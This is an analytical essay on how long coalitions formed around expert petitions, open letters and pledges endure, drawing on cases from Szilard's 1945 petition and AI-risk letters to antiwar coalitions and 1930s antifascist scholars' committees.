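# How long coalitions formed around expert petitions and open letters last

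## What a sign-on coalition is, and how to tell whether it has lasted

A sign-on coalition is a group of people or organisations linked by having signed the same petition, open letter, statement or pledge. Scholars and scientists formed such coalitions against fascism in the 1930s and against nuclear weapons after 1945. Later ones formed around climate change, pandemics and the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The members often agree on little besides the founding threat, meaning the danger cited in the text as the reason for writing it. This raises the question of whether such a coalition holds together once the danger recedes, and what keeps it going or ends it.

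It is hard to tell whether a sign-on coalition has lasted because signing takes little effort and binds nobody. A signatory pays no dues and attends no meetings. Signatories may not accept the whole text, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, in *Recruitment by Petition* (2016), counts among the obstacles to any petition's credibility. *Why They're Worried* (2023) allowed for this when it questioned signatories of that year's "pause letter", which called for a moratorium on training the most powerful AI systems. It asked separately whether the letter reflected the signer's own thoughts, whether a moratorium was necessary and whether one would happen, and a person could have signed while answering no to all three.

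Persuasive texts are also getting easier to write. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares people's ratings of 417 petitions from before and after a petition website added an AI writing tool. Average ratings rose from 2.73 to 3.43 for writing quality and from 2.46 to 3.12 for persuasiveness, but the later petitions achieved no more than the earlier ones.

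Signing is usually easy and safe, but there are exceptions. Carpenter points out that a public list shows opponents whom to intimidate, and an employee who signs against an employer's interest risks more than a retired professor does. But even a risky signature is a single act, and it does not oblige the signatory to do anything the following year.

### Four kinds of text

In a petition, the signatories ask an authority for something. Carpenter divides it into a "prayer", usually addressed to a ruler or a representative body, and a list of its supporters' names. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), asking the president to restrict the use of atomic bombs against Japan.

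An open letter addresses the public, even when it names a specific recipient. In 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published one about what they described as government pressure on AI companies to give up ethical limits on military work. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, they wrote it to create "shared understanding and solidarity" among staff of rival firms, so the signatories were a large part of the intended readership.

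People sign a statement to assert a view. The best-known example on AI is a single sentence from 2023, in which researchers and company heads said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

People who sign a pledge promise to act in a certain way. In 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies, organised the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.

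Organisers and journalists use these labels loosely. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called it a statement, and SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) called it an open letter. Under the definition above it is a petition, because its signatories asked the United States government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary. The weapons pledge also includes a call on governments as well as a promise.

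The wording of a text is a better guide than its title to whether signatories made a promise or only stated a view. The difference matters later, when somebody has to decide whether a signatory has gone back on the text. An engineer who signed the weapons pledge and then builds such a weapon has broken a promise, while someone who signed a statement can only contradict it.

### Breadth against content

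Anyone who drafts a petition or open letter wants many people to sign it and wants their signatures to mean something, but these aims conflict. In an invented example, there are 1,000 possible signatories and three clauses that a drafter might include, and people sign only if they accept every clause in the text.

| Clause added | Share of the 1,000 who accept it | Signatories left if views on the clauses are unrelated | Signatories left if everyone who accepts a stronger clause accepts the weaker ones too |
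|---|---|---|---|
| "The danger is serious" | 90% | 900 | 900 |
| "Governments should regulate it by law" | 60% | 540 | 600 |
| "All work should stop until they do" | 25% | 135 | 250 |

In the third column, each clause removes the same share of the remaining people as it would of the full group, so the final count is 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 135. In the fourth column, the final count depends only on the most demanding clause. Real groups could fall between these two results, or below both if the people who want a halt distrust governments and reject the clause on regulation.

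Suppose the drafter stops after the first clause and collects 900 names. At least 650 of the signatories reject a halt. If a parliament later debates one, all 650 can testify against it without contradicting what they signed. The coalition would still look intact, because the text commits its signatories to so little. The full text would attract at most 250 people, but an observer could tell whether they still supported it.

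In a covering letter of 4 July 1945, *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller*, Szilard (1945) explained that his petition rested on purely moral considerations. He wrote that many arguments of expediency could be made for and against using the bomb, but he saw no point in discussing them in a short petition. A scientist therefore did not have to share Szilard's view of the post-war world to sign.

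The demand also changed. The draft of 3 July, quoted in Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, asked the President to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". The version of 17 July, reprinted in *The Atomic Bomb*, asked him not to use them unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing the terms, had refused to surrender. If that happened, he was to decide in the light of his moral responsibilities. Someone who thought the bomb might prove necessary could sign the second version but hardly the first. The change is equally consistent with Szilard seeking more signatures and with his having second thoughts.

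The American campaign against slavery shows the same trade-off on a much larger scale. The leaders of the American Anti-Slavery Society wanted immediate emancipation everywhere, with no compensation for slaveholders, and most Northerners thought them too radical. Yet Carpenter finds that in the two Congresses before 1837, more than 75 per cent of antislavery petitions asked for abolition in the District of Columbia, where Congress clearly had the power to act. He reads such moderate wording as a way for organisers to find sympathisers who would have been put off by the society's full programme.

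### Four tests of lasting

"Lasting" can mean several things, and a coalition can last in one sense while failing in another. Four tests keep them apart:

- The signatories do not disown the text.
- They act in line with it.
- They sign or act together again.
- An organisation outlives the campaign.

Not disowning the text is the easiest test to pass, because signatories who have lost interest or died pass it by staying silent. Signature totals do not make the test stricter, since they can rise through recruitment even if the earlier signatories no longer support the text. The weapons pledge had 2,400 individual signatories at its launch (Future of Life Institute, 2018) and later reached 5,218, on a page that still invites visitors to add their names.

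A stricter standard is whether signatories act in line with the text. A signatory who publicly acts against what the text asked for has defected. How much this test can detect depends on the text's content. It works well for a pledge or a petition with a definite demand, but it detects almost nothing for the one-clause text in the illustration.

Most sign-on coalitions would be expected to fail the test of signing or acting together again, and the data on this are unusually good for economists. Beyer and Pühringer (2019), in *Divided we stand*, collected 77 texts that economists in the United States signed between 2008 and 2017. These were petitions, and letters for or against presidential candidates. In all, 6,458 people signed, most of them only once. The largest text, with 1,469 names, was a 2017 letter on the economic benefits of immigration, whose authors stressed that both Republicans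 and Democrats had signed it. Only 43 per cent of its signatories signed any other text in the collection, compared with all 88 signatories of a 2012 petition against the Democrats' tax plan.

The 43 per cent mostly reflects what the immigration letter's signatories had signed before it, because the collection ends in the year of the letter and they had little time to sign anything afterwards. It also counts people who signed something else, even if it was with different partners. Still, the contrast with the tax petition is large, and an earlier study points the same way. In *Economist Petitions* (2010), Hedengren and colleagues examined 35 petitions with 6,030 signatories and sorted them by whether the demands would widen or narrow economic liberty. Almost all the active signers leaned heavily to one side or the other, so economists who sign often mostly do so within their own camp. A non-partisan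 coalition, which has no tie to a party and whose members have opposing loyalties or none, cannot count on that habit, so if its members sign together a second time, that is stronger evidence that the coalition has lasted.

A second signing may be a reissue, a new statement by the same organisers or signatories that renews an earlier one. Joint action can also go well beyond signatures. *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017), a review of research on alliances between protest groups, distinguishes groups that come together for a single event from those that work for years in formal, named alliances. Event coalitions are the first kind and have no plan to continue. Enduring coalitions are the second kind and have their own name, staff or rules. An event coalition that disperses after its event has done what it set out to do, so it would be odd to count that as a collapse.

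The last test is whether signatories or organisers set up a successor organisation to carry on the work after the signing. Organisers can use the list of names to find sympathisers and recruit them. Carpenter argues that for many petitions this recruitment matters as much as any effect on the recipient. In 1836 the House of Representatives adopted a "gag rule", under which it set antislavery petitions aside unread. The number of petitions then rose from 159 in the two Congresses before the rule to over 5,000 in the next one alone. Activists often made duplicates and sent only one copy to Washington.

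The people who carried petitions from door to door may have stayed active longest. The Harvard Gazette's *Foreshadowing feminism* (2014) describes research, co-written by Carpenter, according to which canvassing gave antislavery women the skills and contacts for their later activism. The women who canvassed may already have been the most committed, in which case canvassing explains less of their later activism. Either way, organisers can stay active for decades after most signatories have moved on, so the survival of a coalition's office is weak evidence that the original signatories are still united.

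### How a threat recedes

Sometimes a law or treaty gives a coalition what it asked for. Whether the coalition then ends depends partly on how much else its members wanted. Almost a quarter of antislavery petitions between 1837 and 1843 asked for repeal of the gag rule, and the House repealed it in 1844. Anyone who had signed only to defend the right of petition had no further reason to stay, but the abolitionists did, because slavery remained.

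A danger can also persist after the news stops covering it, or after those who had opposed it stop thinking about it. Van Dyke and Amos cite research by Heaney and Rojas on an American antiwar coalition that dissolved after the Democrats won the White House. Many Democrats in the coalition had seen the Republican leadership as the source of the problem, and they stopped mobilising once it was gone, even though American troops were still fighting in Iraq.

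A coalition can also weaken when a new dispute displaces the one that brought its members together. Feminists for Life had worked with the National Organization for Women on an equal rights amendment and against domestic violence. The two groups disagreed about abortion, but feminist organisations seldom discussed it in the early 1970s. Domestic violence remained a problem, but abortion became the central issue after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Roe v. Wade*. Van Dyke and Amos, drawing on work by Kretschmer, report that Feminists for Life then found it increasingly hard to keep partners.

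A coalition may have succeeded if it disbands after a treaty, but not if it disbands with its work unfinished because newspapers have stopped covering the issue. The AI coalitions do not yet fit either case well. The danger their members named has not receded, so they have had to survive fading political attention, commercial rivalry and, more recently, rising alarm.

### The letters that left no record

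Letters that led to nothing further leave few records, so the coalitions historians can study are not a fair sample of all those that people tried to form.

Government petition websites are a rare exception, because their software records failures as well as successes. *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street* (Hale, Margetts and Yasseri, 2013) tracked all 8,326 petitions open on the British Prime Minister's website between February 2009 and March 2011. Only 6 per cent reached the 500 signatures needed for an official reply. Half had stopped growing within 27 days, although most could stay open for a year. *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019) found a similar pattern on a later British site, where 64 per cent of the 10,950 petitions accepted between 2015 and 2017 drew fewer than a hundred signatures and the top ten took 30 per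 cent of all signatures. *Investigating Political Participation and Social Information Using Big Data* (2014) estimated that a petition's "outreach factor", a measure of its power to draw new signatures, fell to 0.1 per cent within ten hours of launch.

The failure rates for petitions on the Downing Street site do not carry over to expert letters, because anybody with an email address could start a petition there, while a letter that a Nobel laureate circulates among colleagues starts from a better position. No comparable register of expert letters exists, so researchers have to search for them. Beyer and Pühringer looked for phrases such as "economist letter", went through the websites of think tanks known to sponsor petitions, and kept only texts with at least seven signatories. Their data therefore leave out drafts that were abandoned after gathering only a few names.

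Fame also distorts the record. According to *Szilard Petition*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, neither the President nor the Secretary of War saw Szilard's petition before the bombing of Hiroshima. By the usual standard it had no effect, but people still read it because the bombing came three weeks later.

Studying only the coalitions that survived can also mislead researchers about causes. Levi and Murphy (2006), in *Coalitions of Contention*, studied the 1999 Seattle protests against the World Trade Organization and included failed attempts to build coalitions. They found that common interests and a shared way of presenting the issue were necessary for a coalition to form but not sufficient. If they had looked only at the coalitions that formed, they would have found common interests in every one and might well have concluded that common interests were the whole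 explanation.

Studies of how long coalitions last have the same problem. Organisations keep archives and commission histories, so a coalition with a successor organisation is more likely to be recorded, and founding one will look like a surer route to survival than it is. Famous cases can show how particular coalitions stayed together or broke up, but they can't be used to estimate the proportion that last.

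## What research on protest coalitions says about survival

Sociologists and political scientists who study alliances between protest groups attribute the alliances' survival mainly to a common threat, money and staff, trust between the people involved, and shared ideas. Nearly all of their evidence concerns organisations that pooled resources and planned events together. People who have signed the same letter may never have met, so these explanations need some adjustment to fit coalitions of signatories.

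### Threat

A common threat can bring together groups that would otherwise stay apart. Staggenborg's *Coalition Work in the Pro-Choice Movement* (1986) examined organisations that campaigned for abortion rights in the United States. According to Van Dyke and Amos, she found that these groups formed coalitions when they faced a threat, such as possible cuts to abortion funding under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They also did so when an opportunity arose, such as a state cutting back its anti-abortion laws.

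Staggenborg's explanation is partly financial. Supporters give more when they fear a loss or think victory is near, so groups that usually compete for the same donors have less reason to do so. When money is short, each group tends to look after itself. If she is right, a coalition might outlast the threat that brought it together by finding another source of income.

A movement can still face a threat after it wins. The abortion-rights movement and its opponents both survived for decades after the Supreme Court legalised abortion throughout the country in 1973, which was what the movement had wanted most. Staggenborg (1995) argues that professional leaders, formal organisations, grass-roots support and the threat from opponents kept the movement active after the ruling. The ruling had given those opponents a reason to mobilise. *Movement and countermovement mobilization in the US abortion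 conflict* also makes this point, and adds that movements need some victories to keep going.

The American movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, by contrast, lost most of its supporters while the wars went on. For *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention*, Heaney and Rojas (2011) collected 5,398 surveys from demonstrators at 27 protests between January 2007 and December 2009, mostly in Washington, New York, Chicago and San Francisco. They asked about party loyalty, membership of organisations, reasons for attending, past activism and political attitudes. They also interviewed 40 leaders and observed smaller gatherings such as vigils, lobbying days and planning meetings.

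The Democrats won Congress in November 2006 and the presidency two years later. According to a University of Michigan press release, *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011), the share of antiwar demonstrators who were Democrats fell from 37 per cent in January 2009 to 19 per cent in November, while the share belonging to third parties rose from 16 to 34 per cent. Econlib (2011), quoting the Wall Street Journal, reports that the largest protest, in January 2007, drew over 100,000 people by the researchers' count, while protests in October 2009 drew only hundreds. President Obama had meanwhile escalated the war in Afghanistan.

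The statistical analysis supports Heaney and Rojas's view that many Democrats had marched against a Republican government, since those with anti-Republican attitudes were more likely to attend protests. Heaney and Rojas later wrote in *Party in the Street*, as quoted in Reason's *How Partisanship Killed the Anti-War Movement*, that the movement declined in response to "a party victory" rather than a policy victory.

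The departure of Democrats cannot account for the whole decline. If a crowd of 1,000 people in January 2009 included 370 Democrats, and only Democrats left until they made up 19 per cent of the crowd, 148 Democrats and 630 others would remain. The crowd would have shrunk by only 22 per cent, but the actual decline was from 100,000 people to a few hundred. Most of the non-Democrats must have stopped coming as well.

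Heaney offers a possible explanation in the press release. He says the Democrats' withdrawal led to the collapse of the movement's largest and broadest coalition, after which the movement relied more on small coalitions and on organisations acting alone. A big coalition can bring out people of every affiliation, and without it many of them may never have heard of a march worth attending. The surveys cannot show how many people left for this reason, because the researchers questioned only people who came to protests.

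More recent research also connects protest with hostility between parties. UConn Today's *Study* (2025) describes work by the political scientist Warner, who used national surveys of thousands of Americans from 2014 to 2022. PsyPost's *Study finds partisan hostility drives protest participation in the United States* reports that people were more likely to protest when they felt threatened by the opposing party, and that loyalty to their own party was not enough to explain this. A non-partisan coalition gives up this motivation, but it should lose fewer members when the government changes hands.

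It is less clear that independence from a party is an advantage overall. Good Authority's *What happened to the antiwar movement*, a review of *Party in the Street*, describes the book's comparison of the antiwar movement with the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, and Occupy Wall Street, a movement against economic inequality. The Tea Party was closest to a political party and had the most success, while Occupy kept the greatest distance from elections. But the Tea Party also had wealthy donors, who had an obvious interest in lower taxes. Because the three movements had such different aims and budgets, comparing them cannot show whether the Tea Party's success came from its party ties or its money.

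### Money, staff and what members get back

The Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network, an alliance of trade unions and environmental groups, lasted ten years. Van Dyke and Amos report that unions provided support staff and means of communication, and that Obach, who studied the network, considered the decline of these resources an integral part of its collapse. Ideological differences and failures in communication also contributed.

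The case had several causes, so it is hard to say which was decisive. Unions may have cut their support because they could no longer afford it, or because they had already lost interest in the alliance. If they had lost interest, the lack of staff would have been as much a result of the break-up as a cause. Either way, the network was weakened by its dependence on one type of member, because the environmental groups had no say over union budgets.

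A rich partner can also change what a coalition asks for. The Ogoni, an indigenous people of the Niger Delta, most wanted to secure their rights and autonomy. Research by Bob, also covered in the review, found that they played down this goal and stressed environmental damage and economic exploitation instead, which won them the support of Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International. As a result, the alliance's public demands no longer matched what the Ogoni, its weaker member, wanted most.

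Roberts-DeGennaro (1986), in *Factors Contributing to Coalition Maintenance*, concluded from a case study that an advocacy coalition's survival also appears to depend on whether it can assure its member organisations of a return on the resources they commit. That return can take forms other than money, such as organising experience. In Los Angeles, a coalition between Korean immigrants, who had more funds, and African Americans, who had longer experience of organising, gave each community something it lacked on its own.

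Coalitions can use up the resources they were supposed to increase. Staff who attend joint meetings have less time for their own organisation, and partners may end up competing for donors. This puts groups under the most pressure to leave when money is scarce, which is also when pooling it looks most attractive. Many American peace groups closed after the Cold War, which also ended their membership in coalitions.

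### Trust and bridge builders

Even a serious and continuing threat may not keep partners together. In September 2005, with the Iraq war in its third year, antiwar groups held a march in Washington that drew more than 300,000 people by the organisers' account. Less than three months later, the leaders of one national antiwar coalition, United for Peace and Justice, announced that they would no longer act jointly with another, Act Now to Stop War and End Racism (ANSWER). Liberation School's *ANSWER’s position on unity in the anti-war movement* (2006), which gives ANSWER's side, calls the decision unilateral.

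Heaney and Rojas (2008), in *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement*, found that ties between the former partners weakened after the split, but groups that had stayed out of the quarrel gained opportunities to act as go-betweens. The movement's many other existing connections limited the damage.

A bridge builder is a person with ties to several member groups who brings them together and settles disputes. Bridge builders know what each side will accept, and each side has some reason to believe them. Van Dyke and Amos cite Corrigall-Brown and Meyer's finding that the connections of just five activists, along with past collaborations between organisations, explained which groups joined Win Without War, a coalition against the invasion of Iraq. They also cite Rose's work on bridge builders who helped environmental, labour and peace groups overcome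 class differences.

Organisers can also drive potential members away. The 2011 study of the antiwar movement, as quoted by MR Online, found that Democrats were significantly less likely to attend rallies that ANSWER led. Heaney and Rojas describe this as a failure of "coalition brokerage" between the movement and the Democratic Party. People may have agreed with the demand to end the war but disliked the group making it.

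Routine practices can also build trust. In an inter-faith coalition that Van Dyke and Amos describe, grass-roots supporters held sessions at which they questioned anyone who had acted in the coalition's name, which kept the officers in line with the membership. Poor communication damages trust. In the 1960s, supporters of the Northern Irish civil rights movement in the United States sometimes learned about their partners' protests from the newspaper, and that alliance eventually collapsed.

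In *Designing Resilient Coalitions*, Zack, Smithson-Stanley and colleagues draw on research in several fields to argue that commitment and trust help make coalitions resilient. The causation could also run the other way, since partners who stay together for years have time to learn to trust each other. Obach observed something like this in Wisconsin, where unions and environmental groups came to support each other on issues they had not previously taken up. They eventually broke up anyway, so this kind of trust offers only limited protection when resources run low.

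### How much members have to agree

Most researchers would expect partners with similar ideas to stay together longer. McCammon and Van Dyke compared many earlier studies and found that ideological agreement was critical to forming coalitions and sometimes enough by itself. Groups can also create the agreement they need. American campaigners for women's suffrage at first had little to do with the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, a mass organisation against alcohol, because the two disagreed about the roles of men and women. The two groups started to work together after the suffragists began to argue that women would bring special knowledge to politics.

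According to Van Dyke and Amos, however, Haydu's study of the late nineteenth-century campaign for pure food found that the groups' different interpretations of the problem helped make a broader coalition possible. The Farmers' Alliance blamed big business in the East for adulterated food. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union held that impure food led to diseased appetites and drinking, while the National Consumers' League appealed to women's role in protecting the household. These groups took a range of political actions together without settling on a common explanation. Presumably each could keep giving its supporters the reasons they already found convincing.

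Van Dyke and Amos reconcile this with the other research by distinguishing loose alliances from close ones. Groups in a loose alliance can endorse a common demand and otherwise act independently. In a close alliance they attend the same meetings and plan events together, so they have to agree on strategy and what to say in public. A formal antiwar coalition in the Netherlands had trouble mobilising people because its members fought over both.

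This reading is sensible, but it comes from comparing studies of movements in different countries and periods, which differed in many ways besides closeness. A better test would follow a single coalition as it became closer and see whether old differences began to cause trouble. Sign-on coalitions allow something like this test, because some begin with a text that people sign for many reasons and later become an organisation with a programme.

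Members of a loose alliance can set aside their disagreements only until events make them unavoidable, as Feminists for Life found when abortion became the central issue.

### One event, a permanent office, or a quiet core

How long a coalition needs these supports depends on its purpose. An event coalition needs much less support than an enduring one, but it still needs more than a common cause. Levi and Murphy found that in Seattle, each group's representatives also had to see a benefit in pooling resources, and had to make credible promises to deliver what they had offered and to help resolve the tensions that would arise.

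Partners find it easier to trust promises for a single event because everyone will soon know who kept them. If a union promises 20 buses for Saturday, the organisers can count them on Saturday. Members of an enduring coalition have to keep contributing without a set date for checking whether the others have done their part, and they also have to deal with new disputes. Staff and rules can help because they make it easier to record who promised what and to settle disputes without starting from scratch.

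Some movements survive without a broad coalition. The sociologist Verta Taylor (1989), in *Social Movement Continuity*, used the term abeyance for a quiet period in which a small core keeps a movement's contacts and ideas alive. She studied the American women's movement after 1945, when the National Woman's Party continued to campaign for an equal rights amendment in an unfavourable climate. Its few members were strongly committed, and their exclusiveness helped hold the group together but made new members hard to attract. The larger women's movement that emerged in the 1960s could draw on networks and goals that this core had preserved.

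Abeyance makes it harder to judge whether a coalition has lasted. The broad alliance may have gone, leaving a core that is older, narrower and more committed than the people who once supported the cause. Most members then count as having dropped out if the test is whether they sign together again or act in line with the original text, even though the organisation has survived.

Carpenter argues that a petition's list of names is a recruiting tool, which suggests one way such a core could form and later grow again. Suppose that 2,000 people sign a letter and one in fifty agrees to do more. The organisers then have 40 volunteers, enough for a working committee, even if the other signatories never think about the letter again. If the threat returns, the committee can also use the list to find people who once cared about it. Some will have moved or changed their minds, and a bridge builder who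 has stayed in touch with them will probably know more about who would still help than the list shows.

### An invented coalition loses its threat

Roberts-DeGennaro's point about returns can serve as a rule for who stays and who leaves. A member stays while the value of joint action, plus the value of its other ties to the coalition, exceeds the cost of belonging. In symbols, it stays while

*w* × *T* + *s* > *c*

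where *T* is the size of the threat on a scale from 0 to 10, *w* is how much the member values joint action per point of threat, *s* is the value of its other ties, and *c* is the cost. The table applies the rule to an invented coalition of four members. The last four columns give what is left after subtracting the cost, and a member leaves when this falls below zero.

| Member | *w* | *s* | *c* | *T* = 10 | *T* = 6 | *T* = 3 | *T* = 0 |
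|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade union | 1.0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | −1 | −4 | −7 |
| Professional society | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Church network | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Research group | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

At the start, all four members gain from belonging. When the threat falls from 10 to 6, the union leaves first. It values joint action twice as highly as any other member, but it also contributes by far the most and has no other reason to stay. The professional society leaves next, then the church network. The research group stays even after the threat is gone, because its other ties, perhaps a shared office and old friendships, are worth more to it than what it contributes.

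In general, a member leaves when *T* falls below (*c* − *s*) ÷ *w*. This threshold is 7 for the union, 4 for the professional society and 2 for the church network. It is negative for the research group, so no reduction in the threat can make that group leave. A member's concern about the danger is therefore a poor predictor of how long it will stay, unless one also knows what membership demands of it and its ties to others.

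One departure can lead to another. Suppose the union had provided the coalition's only paid organiser, and the other members now have to do that work, which reduces each one's gain from membership by 1.5. With the threat still at 6, the professional society's gain of 1 becomes a loss of 0.5, so it leaves too. Without the extra work, it would have stayed until the threat fell below 4. Something similar may have happened in Wisconsin when union support declined, and in the antiwar movement when the loss of Democrats led to the collapse of its broadest coalition.

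Rising costs can also break up a coalition while the threat is at its height. If the professional society's cost rises from 2 to 6 because a large donor objects to the campaign, the society leaves even with the threat at 10. It would still believe in the danger, though observers might infer from its exit that it didn't.

### What to expect of people who signed

For signatories with nothing more to do, *c* is close to zero, so under the rule they have no reason to leave, however small the threat becomes. Organisers learn more when they ask for something demanding, such as a second signature against an employer's wishes, a donation or a year of committee work. If the threat has receded by then, most signatories will probably not respond, and those who do will probably be mainly people with other ties to the organisers.

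A change of government should most affect coalitions whose members see one party as the danger. If they behave like the antiwar Democrats, their numbers will drop after that party loses an election, even though the policy continues. A non-partisan coalition should not shrink in this way. If it does, either its members were more partisan than they seemed or they believed the new government's promises.

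Haydu's finding suggests that disagreement among signatories poses little danger while they share only a text. It should become a problem when some of them set up an organisation, because they then have to choose a programme, a spokesperson and a way to spend money. A short statement that people signed for many different reasons may be especially hard to turn into an organisation. Bridge builders should matter most at this stage, and those who stay should be more alike in their views than the original signatories were.

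A coalition that wins a law or treaty should last longer if organised opponents try to reverse that win, as happened with the abortion-rights movement. Without such opponents, its survival would depend more on staff, money and friendships, or on whether it can take up another danger its members also care about.

These expectations go well beyond the evidence for them. Most of the studies concern organisations, which can promise buses, withdraw staff or send a delegate to settle a dispute. An individual signatory can seldom do any of this. Heaney and Rojas surveyed individuals, but only people who had gone to a demonstration, which takes more effort than signing a letter or petition.

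There is less research on how long coalitions last than on how they form. Van Dyke and Amos call for more work on how a coalition's structure affects its longevity and note that few studies deal with right-wing coalitions. ECMap's *Harvesting the Wisdom of Coalition Literature Review* (2013), which covers community coalitions, found that authors used different definitions and measures of success, and that valid long-term comparisons were lacking.

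## Scholars' manifestos against fascism, 1934 to 1942

In the 1930s, scholars in France and the United States published manifestos against fascism and then used them to found an organisation in each country. Both organisations split while fascism was spreading, although research on protest coalitions suggests that a growing threat should have held them together.

### The French vigilance committee

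On 6 February 1934, far-right leagues rioted in Paris and tried to force their way into parliament. Fifteen people died and more than 1,500 were injured, according to *El Comité de Vigilance des Intellectuels Antifascistes* (Pasolini, 2016). The new prime minister, Édouard Daladier, had to resign, and Gaston Doumergue replaced him. Many on the left believed that France faced a fascist takeover, though some later historians think the danger was smaller than it seemed at the time.

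François Walter, a government auditor who wrote as Pierre Gérôme, worked with two leaders of the schoolteachers' union to bring antifascist intellectuals together. On 5 March three well-known scholars from different parts of the left signed the founding manifesto, *Aux travailleurs* ("To the Workers"). The philosopher Émile Chartier, known as Alain, was a pacifist close to the Radicals, a centre-left party. The ethnologist Paul Rivet was a Socialist, and the physicist Paul Langevin supported the Communist Party's causes without being a member. They offered to fight fascism alongside the workers, whatever their other differences.

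The Comité de vigilance des intellectuels antifascistes, which grew out of this text, had 6,000 members in Paris and the provinces by early 1935. Early supporters included the novelist André Gide, the surrealist André Breton and the historian Lucien Febvre, but much of its growth came from teachers.

Gérôme saw early that opposing fascism committed people to little. In June 1934 he wrote in *Vigilance*, the committee's bulletin, that everybody now denounced fascism, corruption and the power of finance, even people who behaved like fascists but refused the name. Members set themselves apart by offering their services to workers' organisations, which gave them a clear and effective domestic programme. In May 1935 Rivet won a municipal election as the only candidate of the left. The committee also initiated the mass demonstration of 14 July 1935, at which the Popular Front, an alliance of Communists,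 Socialists and Radicals, presented itself to the public.

Members had no comparable programme for dealing with Germany, though at first they hardly needed one. Racine (2010) reports in *Guéhenno, Europe et le pacifisme dans les années trente* that they saw no conflict between fighting fascism at home and fighting it abroad, and that all of them accepted the slogan "war is not inevitable". They believed that fascism led to war, so those who mainly wanted peace could support the same demands as those who mainly wanted to defeat fascism, such as disarmament and a revision of the peace treaties. In April 1935 the writer Jean Guéhenno, who sat on the committee's first governing bodies, still refused to choose between pacifism and antifascism, but wrote that he chose peace between peace and Hitlerism.

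The French human rights league, which shared some members with the committee, had the same difficulty. According to the league's own account of its antifascist work, LDH (2019), opposing French fascism caused little trouble among members, but they found it much harder to say how France could both keep the peace and contain the fascist states.

In May 1935 France and the Soviet Union signed a pact of mutual assistance, and Stalin endorsed French military defence. The committee's pacifists, who remembered the First World War and in some cases distrusted communism, disliked both. The two sides attacked each other in several journals, then toned down the dispute to avoid endangering the Popular Front. In March 1936 German troops occupied the Rhineland in breach of the peace treaties. That June, Langevin and a group of Communists and sympathisers who wanted firmness towards Hitler left the committee's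 governing board. The majority still favoured negotiation and treaty revision.

The three founders could still work together. In 1936 Rivet, Langevin and Alain all signed the committee's pamphlet *Non ! la guerre n'est pas fatale !*, whose title repeated the slogan everyone accepted. They agreed that war was avoidable, but not on how to avoid it.

The Communist group came back in February 1937, but the arguments continued, first over whether to intervene in the Spanish Civil War and then over Czechoslovakia. At the June 1938 congress, Gérôme named "extreme pacifism" as one cause of the committee's weakness. Gérôme, the main organiser, and Rivet, the president, left in October, shortly after Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia under the Munich agreement. The last issue of *Vigilance* appeared in July 1939, less than two months before the Second World War.

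Gérôme, quoted by Pasolini, called the committee a resounding failure in 1983 because its members had united against fascism and war but experienced both, along with a defeat. He also argued that without the committee, fascism would have become a normal part of French politics. If he was right, the committee achieved much of what its founders had wanted in 1934, before Hitler's foreign policy became the main issue.

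### Boas's manifesto and the American committee

Many American scientists had traditionally avoided politics. During the Depression, an influential group of them adopted what the publisher's summary of Kuznick's *Beyond the Laboratory* calls "a new ethic of social reform". Franz Boas, an anthropologist at Columbia University, was one of the most active. In 1936 he announced his retirement so that he could campaign full-time against racism and fascism.

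In December 1938 Boas released a manifesto in which 1,284 American scientists declared that defending democracy was the only way to preserve intellectual freedom and ensure scientific progress. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Resolution Urges Scientists to War On Fascist Forces* (1938), Boas said that the text built on a resolution of the American Association for the Advancement of Science that science was independent of national boundaries. JTA's *Manifesto by 1,284 Noted U.S. Scientists Denounces Racialism, Fascist Position on Science* quotes him as saying that "the present outrages in Germany" made a firm antifascist stand more necessary. At this stage the growing threat helped recruitment.

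Boas then set up the American Committee for Democracy and Intellectual Freedom. According to JTA's *Scientists, Educators Form Body to Promote Democracy, Intellectual Freedom*, it began with 53 scientists and educators, including the Nobel laureates Robert Millikan, Arthur Compton and Harold Urey. In 1939 its New York branch published a second manifesto, this time by educators. JTA's *2,169 Educators, Publicists Call for Defense of Democracy, Hit Race Propaganda* counted signatories from 410 institutions, including 156 college and university presidents. Bullert's *The Committee for Cultural Freedom and the Roots of McCarthyism* (2013) gives a higher total of 2,391 signatories.

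Bullert points out that these campaigns never mentioned Stalin's treatment of scholars. He is openly hostile to Boas, whom he regards as the leading fellow traveller among American scientists, but Boas's own letters show the silence was deliberate. When a colleague resigned from another antifascist group because Communists had taken it over, Boas wrote that he had so far "had to avoid certain issues" to preserve the antifascist front.

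In May 1939 the philosophers John Dewey and Sidney Hook founded the rival Committee for Cultural Freedom, which classed the Soviet Union with Nazi Germany as a totalitarian state. Boas found its purpose "seemingly identical" to that of his own committee and suggested that his group work among scientists and academics while Dewey's worked among writers and artists. Dewey's members rejected a merger that October because only their own organisation opposed every form of totalitarianism, and the executive of Boas's committee unanimously rejected the merger in December.

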